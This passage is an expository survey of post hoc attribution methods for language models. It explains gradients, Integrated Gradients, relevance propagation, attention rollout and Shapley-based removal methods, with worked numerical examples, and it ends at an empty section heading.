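# Post hoc explanations of large language models: from tokens to phrases, sentences and documents

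## What is a post hoc explanation of a language model?

A post hoc explanation of a language model is an account, given after the fact and without changing the model, of why a trained model gave a particular output. The most common form is a copy of the input text with some words highlighted, where a darker colour means a larger contribution to the output. Developers use these explanations to look for errors and biases, and users to decide how far to rely on an answer. Courts or regulators may want them when a decision has caused harm. The methods were first developed on short texts and single words, and critics often complain that they reveal little about phrases, sentences and documents, which people mostly use to express what they mean.

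### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reprints a film review in which the actor's name "van damme" is split into "van", "dam" and "me". Each token in the model's fixed vocabulary has an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in the model's calculations. The network passes these lists through many layers. Each layer updates the numbers at each position using information from other positions, so "bank" beside "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" beside "loan".

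To produce the next token, the network multiplies its final list of numbers by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes this step for the transformer, the standard design of language model. After "The capital of Germany is", a good model gives "Berlin" most of the probability, "Bonn" much less and "Paris" less still. These three candidates come from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026).

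A program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

So every token of the answer is first an output and then an input, a fact on which Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, builds a whole argument. Ask a model to translate "The dog is black" into French and it writes "Le chien est noir". By the time it reaches "noir" it is working from the English sentence and also from its own "Le chien est", and an explanation of "noir" could reasonably point to either. (Diffusion language models are an exception. They refine a whole text over many steps and have no fixed left-to-right order.)

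### Explaining a finished model

A post hoc explanation of a language model is one constructed after the model has made its prediction, taking the trained model as given (*When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, 2026). *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists the practical advantages of such explanations: a court can ask for one long after the event, they fit the way banking regulators already audit models, and they cannot make the model perform worse.

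The main alternative to a post hoc explanation is a model that is interpretable by design. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the criterion that the parts a person can read must be part of the computation itself, so that editing them changes the output. Mechanistic interpretability studies the neurons and connections of an ordinary trained model to find out how the network carries out a task. Gao and colleagues count this as post hoc too, since it also starts from a finished model. The complaint about phrases and documents mainly concerns methods that explain an output by pointing to parts of the text.

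Ordinary training rewards a language model only for predicting well, not for being explainable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that post hoc methods can succeed in principle but come with no guarantee. That seems fair, though built-in interpretability is also a claim that needs verifying. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), citing attention, which many researchers took to be self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on that view.

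### Attribution and its terms

Most post hoc methods produce an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to a chosen output.

One is the target score, the single number that the attribution divides among the inputs. For a classifier, this may be the logit of the predicted label. For a model that writes text, it is often the log-probability of a token or of a whole answer. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the product above into a sum, with one term per token.

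The other is the baseline, the reference input against which contributions count. "How much did this word matter?" means little until one adds "compared with what?" The baseline might be a blank, a mask symbol, a list of zeros in place of the embedding, or even a paraphrase of the sentence. If f(x) is the target score for the real input and f(x′) the target score for the baseline, many methods aim for scores a₁ to aₙ that satisfy

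a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

This property, called completeness, guarantees that the scores add up to the correct total, but not that each score is correct. Changing the baseline changes the scores for the same output. After surveying such choices, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

An additive explanation treats the effect of a group of words as the sum of their separate scores, but the effects of words often don't add up this way. Sun, Yang and colleagues give the example of "the movie is fascinating", where the word "fascinating" explains a positive verdict. If "not" is added before it, the part that matters is the span "not fascinating". Suppose the target score for "positive" is 0 with both words blanked out, +3 with "fascinating" alone, −1 with "not" alone, and −2 with both. The separate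 effects add up to +2, but the joint effect is −2. The difference of −4 is the interaction, the part of a group's effect that is not the sum of its members' separate effects. An additive explanation can only include the interaction in the scores of the two words. If the method splits it equally, "fascinating" gets +1 and "not" gets −3. These scores add up to the correct total of −2, but they still show "fascinating" as counting in the film's favour.

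### The families of method

Gradient methods measure how much the target score would move if a token's embedding changed very slightly, which requires access to the model's internals. Attention scores also come from inside the model. They are the weights it gives to other tokens as it computes, and researchers have argued for years over whether a large weight means a large influence.

Removal methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. They delete, mask or replace part of the input and measure how the target score changes. The simplest version removes one word at a time. Others remove many combinations of words. Some of these, such as LIME, then fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the language model near one input. Others, such as SHAP, use an idea from game theory to average each word's effect over the combinations. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*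 (2026) names LIME and Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, as the landmarks of the early work on text. Both are almost a decade old and still widely used.

Interaction methods score combinations of tokens or spans. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates how these scores differ from token scores with a fact-checking task, where a model compares a claim about the Rodney King riots with a piece of evidence. Token scores might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA". These words are relevant, but the list does not show that the model matched anything in the claim with anything in the evidence. Scores for pairs of tokens might link "USA" with "California". Scores for pairs of spans might link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which lets a reader see a piece of reasoning.

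A concept explanation attributes a model's output to an idea that different words can express. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a classifier labels a news item "business" because "retail sales" signals the economy and "the government said" signals politics. Many early systems of this kind trained the concept finder together with the classifier, so they were not strictly post hoc, but researchers can also look for concept explanations of a model that is already trained.

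Explanations in words are the most flexible family. A model, often the one that gave the answer, writes a reason for it. The reason can be as general as one likes and can mention things that appear nowhere in the input, but it can also be entirely made up. Step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a borderline case of post hoc explanation, because it may shape the answer. Madsen and colleagues see a trade-off across all the families, in which more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect what the model did less closely.

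### Looking right and being right

That trade-off depends on the distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg drew the distinction in the form this field usually uses, and complained that many researchers conflated the two.

If a model labels the review "A warm, funny film with a superb cast. 9/10." as positive, an explanation might highlight "warm", "funny" and "superb". This explanation is plausible, because most readers would have chosen the same words. But the model may have learned in training to label a review positive whenever it contains a 9 before a slash, and the adjectives may have had no effect. In that case the explanation is unfaithful, and readers could not tell this from the highlighting alone.

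An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this system would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because a person who could tell by eye whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the highlighted words to see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since each is a simplification, so they ask for faithfulness to be measured by degree rather than as a yes or no.

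### The units of explanation

An attribution also needs a unit of explanation, the piece of text that receives one score. The unit can be a token, phrase, sentence, paragraph or document. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) describes this choice as crucial and often overlooked. Some software now lets users choose the unit. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that splits a text into words, sentences or paragraphs and lets users mark their own spans.

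The right unit of text to score depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which of ten retrieved reports led to an answer needs scores for documents, while someone checking a date needs scores for much smaller units. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to sentence-level methods because a user may care about one number, year or name. Still, most methods score tokens, for reasons that have more to do with engineering than with language.

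A language model takes in text as tokens, so any program that runs the model already has the text split into them. The program can score each token without deciding where a phrase begins or what counts as a sentence. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) calls token scores a convenient first choice for this reason.

Tokens also have gradients, because the model represents each one as an embedding, which can vary smoothly. A sentence has no embedding of its own at the input, so gradient methods normally score a sentence by pooling the scores of its tokens. Removal methods can delete a sentence as easily as a word, so when they score tokens, they do so by convention.

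Zafar and colleagues point out that the field borrowed many of its methods from work on images and tables of data. Each column in a table, such as age or income, means something by itself, so it makes sense to give each one a score. The borrowed methods score each token in the same way, even one like "me" from "van damme", which means nothing by itself.

The difficulty was easy to miss in the early test cases. Much of the work explained classifiers that labelled single sentences as positive or negative, and one strong adjective often decides the label. But the survey by Madsen and colleagues includes the sample sentence "we never feel anything for these characters", which is clearly negative even though hardly any of its words are negative on their own.

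Scoring tokens is still the default. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of gradient methods that score tokens for current language models. Two of them beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, on tests that also work by removing tokens.

### The charge

Critics say that post hoc methods fail on units of text longer than a token, such as phrases, sentences and documents. Different critics mean different things by this, and one version of the claim could be true while another is false.

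Zafar and colleagues object that token scores strip words of their context, mark too many of them (often repeats or synonyms), and scatter the marks across the page, so readers have to piece the meaning back together. Separate scores also misdescribe the model's computation when words act jointly, as "not" and "fascinating" do, however clearly the scores are displayed. Sun gives this as the reason for moving to interactions and spans. Madsen and colleagues add that a highlight has to refer to specific tokens, so it can hardly convey that a letter sounds insincere or that an argument is circular.

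A similar objection concerns outputs. Sun, Yang and colleagues noted in 2021 that existing methods mainly suited classification, and that with generated text it is hard to connect a specific token with the entire sequence. Language models now write reports and long chains of reasoning, so this objection applies to far more of their use than it did then.

However, some methods score units of text larger than tokens. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) presents a method that attributes outputs to sentences without access to the model's internals, and other methods work on passages or documents. Scoring sentences does not by itself answer the critics, since a sentence's score could be as unfaithful as a word's, but it does make their criticism testable by experiment.

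## How do gradients and attention score tokens?

Someone with access to a model's internals can compute how the target score responds to tiny changes in each embedding, trace the score backwards through the layers, or read the attention weights. These methods normally produce one score per token, though some could score larger units with small changes to their formulas.

### Gradients

A token's embedding may hold thousands of numbers, and the target score f has a slope with respect to each of them. The list of slopes is the gradient. A reader wants one score per token, so the method has to reduce the list to a single number. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe the usual choices: the average slope, the sum of the absolute slopes, the length of the gradient vector, or its dot product with the embedding. The dot product is called gradient-times-input.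 If eₜₖ is the k-th number in the embedding of token t, then

score of token t = Σₖ eₜₖ × ∂f/∂eₜₖ.

Absolute values and lengths are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against the output. In a sentiment example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method marked the word "questionable" as important, but gradient-times-input was the only gradient method to mark it as negative.

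Gradient-times-input comes from linear models, where an input's coefficient times its value is exactly what that input contributes to the output. This need not hold for language models, which are not linear. Suppose that each token is a single number and that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1, and the slope with respect to x₂ is also 1, so gradient-times-input gives each token a score of 1. Because each token gets full credit for an effect that needs both, the scores add up to 2, although the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline.

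Gradients can also give too little credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though the output depends entirely on it. Something similar can happen when a model is nearly certain of its answer, because small changes to the input then hardly change the probability.

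### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to fix this. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here i stands for one number in one embedding, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its embedding. For x₁·x₂, the point at fraction α of the path is (α, α), so both slopes there equal α. The average of α between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so each token gets 1/2, and the scores add up to the output of 1. For the function that flattens out, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope of 1/2 times the distance of 2 gives x its full credit of 1.

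Adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total rise, so the scores sum to the correct total, a property called completeness. This holds as long as the function has no sudden jumps, which mixture-of-experts models can have. A program approximates the integral by adding slopes at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to get within 5% of the correct total, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. In that system, the scores attributed the German "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" to "morning". Token scores are well suited to finding bugs that involve a single word. In a model that classified questions by answer type, they showed that the name "charles" wrongly triggered "yes or no".

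The case for Integrated Gradients rests largely on axioms. For example, two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, and so should two inputs that play identical roles. Among methods that add up slopes along a single path, only Integrated Gradients, which uses a straight line, always treats such inputs alike. Sarpong and Commey note that several sets of axioms lead to the same formula, but that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also leave some choices open. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁. Switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

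The path from baseline to input is also harder to justify for text than for images. A photograph faded to black is still an image at every step, but a point halfway between the embedding of "good" and a list of zeros does not correspond to any word. The model never had to process such points in training, yet its slopes there count towards the score. The usual baseline, all zeros, is not a valid text input either. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero would represent a complete lack of importance. This is a reasonable defence of the baseline, but not of the points in between. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes a 2024 variant that bends the path to stay closer to the embeddings of real words, and reports better results with it on sentiment and question answering.

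Besides zeros and mask tokens, the same notes list padding tokens, the average embedding and random text as baselines, and the choice can change the scores entirely. In the example of x₁·x₂, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) leaves the total to divide at 1, because the function is 0 at both points. But x₁ now stays at 1 along the whole path and gets a score of 0, while x₂ gets 1. Both sets of scores are complete, but the first measures what the two words add to a blank text, and the second measures what the second word adds once the first is there.

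### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the logit of the chosen answer back through the network, one layer at a time, from the output to the embeddings. A typical rule divides each neuron's share of the logit, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron's value of 10 came from inputs of 6 and 4, they receive 60% and 40% of its relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the amounts in every layer add up to the logit, a property called conservation. A token's score is the total relevance that arrives at its embedding.

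Transformers complicate this because attention multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the text. This raises the same problem as x₁·x₂, which is how to divide credit for a product. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares two solutions. One treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. The other, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between weights and values, as Integrated Gradients does with x₁·x₂, and then traces the weights' half back to the tokens that determined them.

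Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found that *AttnLRP* scores were more faithful than those of rival methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5. The method takes about as much computation as one gradient, whereas Integrated Gradients needs dozens or hundreds of gradients. Later papers have fixed problems in the approach. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored positional encoding, the part of the network that represents word order, and so broke conservation. Each new type of layer has also needed its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids this by attaching rules to the basic operations that the software already records when it computes gradients.

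Relevance propagation can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways, which violates one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw, but it seems less serious if the aim is to learn how a particular network reached its answer.

### Attention weights and rollout

Attention is the step in which a position in the text takes in information from other positions. The network computes three lists of numbers for each position, called the query, the key and the value. The weight that a position with query q gives to position t, with key kₜ, is

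αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ/√d),

where d is the length of the key. The position then takes in the weighted sum of the values, Σₜ αₜvₜ. The weights are positive, they add up to 1, and they cost nothing extra to compute, so it is tempting to read them as an explanation.

A model has many layers, each with several sets of attention weights called heads. Averaging over the heads can rank the tokens differently from taking the maximum. A bigger problem is that by the second layer, the list of numbers at a position no longer represents only its own token. A large weight on the position of "film" may reflect information that position has already taken in from "boring".

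Attention rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), is meant to correct for this mixing. Each layer combines a position's old numbers with what attention brings in. Rollout assumes that the two count equally, so it replaces the matrix of attention weights A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. It then multiplies these matrices across the layers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) describes the result as a sum over all the paths from an input token to a later position.

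Suppose there are two tokens and two layers, and in both layers the second position gives a weight of 0.8 to the first position and 0.2 to itself. After accounting for the old numbers that each position keeps, these weights become 0.4 and 0.6. Information from the first token can reach the final state of the second position by crossing over in the second layer (0.4), or by crossing over in the first layer and staying there (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). The first token's rollout score is therefore 0.64, and the second token's is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout matches gradients and the effects of blanking out tokens better than raw attention does. Rollout still leaves out what the values contain and everything the network does outside attention.

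### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) require that attention weights agree with other measures of importance and that different weights lead to different predictions. They tested models for classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions before applying attention, and none were transformers.

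Jain and Wallace found that attention did not consistently agree with gradients, and that changing the attention weights did not always change the prediction. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On newsgroup posts it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. In one negative review, the model put its largest weight on "waste", but a different set of weights that emphasised "was" left the prediction unchanged at 0.01. In their view, the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

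*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and altered them one example at a time, which does not show that a trained model would ever produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to find alternatives. They also argued that a second explanation does not invalidate the first. They were less critical of the correlation tests. According to Lopardo and colleagues, later studies found that models trained to use alternative weights performed poorly, which suggests that the learned weights carry useful information.

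When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the way a recurrent network mixes information across words. The position of "was" already holds information about the words around it, and the attention weight applies to all of that information, not just to "was".

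Lopardo and colleagues approached the dispute through mathematics. They analysed a transformer with a single attention layer and derived its gradient exactly. With one head it is

∇f = αₜ × [Wᵥᵀw + (w·(vₜ − v̄)/√d) Wₖᵀq],

where w holds the weights of the final layer, Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of the values. The attention weight αₜ multiplies the whole expression, which helps to explain why attention and gradients partly agree. The bracket contains what attention leaves out, including whether the token pushes the output up or down. If the final layer turns a token's value into zero, the token adds nothing to the output, however large its weight.

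They conclude that gradient and removal methods give more insight than the weights alone. Their model has one layer and few of the nonlinear steps of a real one, so the formula does not apply to current systems. The basic objection still applies, because a deeper network does even more computation between the weights and the output. Attention weights are evidence of where information moved, but they are a poor measure of how much that information affected the output.

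### What newer methods change

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that keeps the values and later computations that rollout discards. The method divides the list of numbers at every position into components, one for each input token. At the start, each position contains only its own token's component. The method then runs the model forward with the attention weights fixed, so each component passes through attention separately. In the feedforward layers, it divides each neuron's output among the components with a softmax, giving more to those that better match the neuron's input pattern. A token's score is its component's final contribution to the answer's logit, and the scores add up exactly to that logit.

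For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris", DePass gives "capital" a score of 8.94 and "France" 5.06, out of a total of about 17.1. Rollout gives every word 0.13. Integrated Gradients gives "France" 0.00, which is hard to believe because it implies that the word played no part in the answer.

Hong and colleagues tested the method by masking the highest-scoring tokens in factual prompts and in sentences where the model has to work out who receives an object. Masking its top tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking those from the gradient and attention methods they compared it with. When they kept only the top tokens instead, all the methods did about equally well, though those based on attention did slightly better.

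The softmax is a heuristic, and the results depend heavily on it. On the factual prompts, masking the top tenth of tokens changed the answer's probability by 80.8% when the softmax was used to divide the neurons' output, and by 64.8% and 59.4% with two other ways of dividing it.

HETA, from Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, adds second derivatives, which measure how the slopes themselves change. These can pick up an influence where the slope is zero. The score of token i is

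Mᵢ × (0.5 Sᵢ + 0.5 Iᵢ).

HETA scores each token using three quantities, M, S and I. M comes from a version of attention rollout that also counts the size of the value vectors. S measures the second derivatives, and I measures how far the model's predictions shift when the token is masked. All three are nonnegative, so HETA can't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

S includes second derivatives only with respect to each token's own embedding, so it omits the mixed derivatives that capture interactions between words. For x₁·x₂, the second derivatives it includes are both zero, while the mixed derivative is 1. Any credit for a joint effect must therefore come from the masking term.

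Pramanik and colleagues report large gains for HETA. One test changes the input according to the token scores and measures how much the output changes. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3 on a set of long-range dependencies, while the best competing method scored 2.05. On Llama-3.1 70B, the scores were 9.9 and 1.55. Part of this advantage may come from HETA's masking term, which measures something close to what the test measures.

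In another test, each text joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer. The test measured the share of the score on the passage minus the share on the story. HETA led again, with 4.80 against 3.60 on GPT-J. But two shares that sum to 1 can't differ by more than 1 when no score is negative, so the published numbers must be on some other scale. HETA needs more time and memory than the other methods, particularly on long texts. For the 70B model, the researchers computed second derivatives in only the last six layers.

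Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) focus on long texts in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*. They hid a made-up password in pages of unrelated text, asked the model for it, and measured how much of each method's total score fell on the instructions, the password message and the question. Existing methods gave most of their score to the unrelated text, often to words like "the" and to sentence breaks.

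Their alternative, Attention Bias Optimization, grew out of an experiment with three contradictory passwords. The model preferred the first. When the researchers added a growing bias to the attention given to the second message, the probability of its password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the answer flipped. The method turns this into a search. It gives each token i a bias bᵢ, applies it in every head and layer, and adjusts the biases to minimise

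−log p(answer | text, b) + λ Σᵢ σ(bᵢ).

The first part rewards biases that make the answer more likely. The second penalises large biases; σ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The biases that remain are the scores.

With Mistral-7B, the new method put 45% of its score on the relevant text in 1,000-token prompts, compared with 20% for the best existing method. In 10,000-token prompts, the shares were 15% and 6%, while spreading the score evenly would have given 0.7%. The new method therefore put about 85% of its score on text that was irrelevant by design, but its ranking of tokens was more useful than that suggests, because small errors on thousands of tokens add up to a large share. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring 95% of tokens from a set of question-answering prompts, Qwen3-14B still answered 51% correctly, compared with 36%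 when they used the best rival method's scores.

The method also measures something slightly different from the others. It finds tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more, and these may not be the tokens that most influenced the answer in the original run. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs and that a separate search for every example takes a lot of computation.

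The main comparisons for DePass, HETA and Attention Bias Optimization leave out AttnLRP, so their gains over older or different methods do not show which approach is now best.

### From tokens to larger units

Gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation represent each token as a vector at the input, while rollout represents it as a row and column of the attention matrix. Sentence scores are therefore usually sums of token scores. Integrated Gradients can use a baseline x′ that blanks out a single sentence and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The scores then add up to exactly the effect of that sentence, but this total is the difference in model output, f(x) − f(x′), which can be computed by running the model twice, without gradients.

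The newer methods could be extended to sentences more easily. Attention Bias Optimization could give all the tokens in a sentence one shared bias, much as Zhang and colleagues did by hand with the second password message. HETA could mask a whole sentence and take second derivatives over all its embeddings together, which would include the interactions between its words that the current formula omits.

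DePass can treat several tokens as one unit by placing them in the same component at the start. Hong and colleagues did this for words that the model splits into pieces. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the pieces "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, for a total of 7.43, but the whole word scores 6.38 as a single component. For the surname in "Danielle Darrieux", the pieces total 6.05 and the whole scores 4.12. With fixed attention weights, merging components makes no difference in the attention step, so the gap must arise in the feedforward layers, where the softmax divides credit differently among fewer components. The same formulas would accept a phrase or a sentence as a component, but the published examples cover only words and names.

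## How do removal methods score tokens?

Removal methods compare a model's outputs on altered copies of a text. They differ in which tokens they remove together and what they substitute for those tokens.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one token at a time and measures how far the target score drops. If x₋ᵢ is the text without token i, then

score of token i = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ).

A text of n tokens takes n + 1 runs of the model. Each score is easy to interpret, but the scores may not add up to the correct total. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that two inputs that matter only together each get full credit, the same double counting that gradient-times-input produces for x₁·x₂. Repetition causes the opposite error. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough for a positive verdict, removing just one changes nothing, so both score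 0.

Suppose a sentiment model is given the phrase "not interesting". Its score for "positive" is 0 when the input contains neither word, +2 for "interesting" alone, −0.5 for "not" alone and −1.5 for both. Leave-one-out gives "interesting" −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1, and "not" −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. These add up to −4.5, three times the two words' actual combined effect of −1.5. "Interesting" gets a negative score because leave-one-out tests it only with "not" present.

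### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits its surrogate model to a text as follows:

1. Give each distinct word a switch zᵢ, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not.
2. Set the switches at random many times, and run the model on each altered text.
3. Weight each altered text by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
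4. Pick a small number of words to keep in the explanation, and find the values of w that minimise Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)]².

The fitted wᵢ are the scores. A short list of words is easy to read and can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that was 94% accurate at separating newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

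The width σ can change the scores a good deal, and even whether a word counts for or against the film, but a reader of the explanation may never see which width was used. "Not interesting" has only four versions, so LIME can try them all. If all four count equally, "interesting" gets +0.5 and "not" gets −2. If each removed word halves a version's weight, they get 0 and −2.5. If the weight falls so steeply that the empty text hardly counts, the scores approach the leave-one-out values of −1 and −3.5.

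Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the original text. But the program can measure and report how badly the surrogate fits the altered texts.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are tokens, and v(S) is the target score when only the tokens in the set S are present. Imagine starting with none of the tokens and adding them one at a time. A token's Shapley value is the change in the score when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival:

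φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S that leaves out token i, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

The two words in "not interesting" can be added in two orders. If "interesting" is added first, it raises the score by 2, and "not" then lowers it by 3.5. If "not" is added first, it lowers the score by 0.5, and "interesting" then lowers it by 1. The average over both orders is +0.5 for "interesting" and −2 for "not", which add up to the total change of −1.5.

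Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the correct total, an absent input gets 0, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every context. This last property is called consistency. The proof takes v as given, but Sarpong and Commey say that the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley method, because it determines what it means for a word to be absent.

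Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses different weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a copy of the text that keeps the set S the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In a ten-token text, a copy that lacks one token has 70 times the weight of a copy that lacks five. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty one, so the surrogate has to match both exactly.

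KernelSHAP first runs the model on the full and empty texts. It then samples other copies, drawing those with larger weights more often, runs the model on each, and solves the regression under the two constraints. For "not interesting", only the two single-word copies remain, and they have equal weight. Fitting these two copies without the constraints would give +2 for "interesting" and −0.5 for "not", which add up to +1.5. The scores must add up to −1.5, so the regression lowers each by 1.5, which gives +0.5 and −2 again.

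### The cost of trying every subset

Exact Shapley values require the target score for every subset of the tokens. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for 10 tokens, about a million for 20 and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Anything longer than a short sentence therefore needs sampling, which adds noise.

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) measured this noise by explaining one prediction from census data 250 times. Nearly all the error was variance, meaning that the scores scattered around the right values instead of being consistently too high or too low. For a closely related estimator, they showed that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They reduced the noise by pairing each sampled subset with its complement, so that every token is present in one and absent from the other.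 They also showed how to estimate the remaining uncertainty, which lets a program stop sampling when the scores have settled.

With LIME, too, two runs on the same sentence can rank the words differently even though the model has not changed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists LIME's random sampling as one source of uncertainty in its explanations. A reader who sees only one highlighted text cannot tell that another run might differ.

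*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* estimates that calculating Shapley values takes a couple of hundred model calls or more for one output token. Naudot and colleagues describe a version that needs fewer calls. It slides a window along the text and calculates Shapley values only for the tokens inside it, leaving everything else in place. A window of one token is the same as leave-one-out, and a window as long as the text gives the full calculation. With a window of three, a 100-token text takes at most 784 calls. But the scores no longer add up to the correct total, and the method never removes two distant words together, so if "superb" opens a review and "brilliant" closes it, both can still score 0.

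Another option is to train a second network to predict Shapley values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does this for models that read both images and text, and compares the predictions with KernelSHAP scores based on 1,500 subsets per input. This approach moves most of the computation into training but adds the second network's errors. Grouping tokens into sentences or passages, as ContextCite and TextGenSHAP do, also cuts the number of subsets.

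### What removal does to a text

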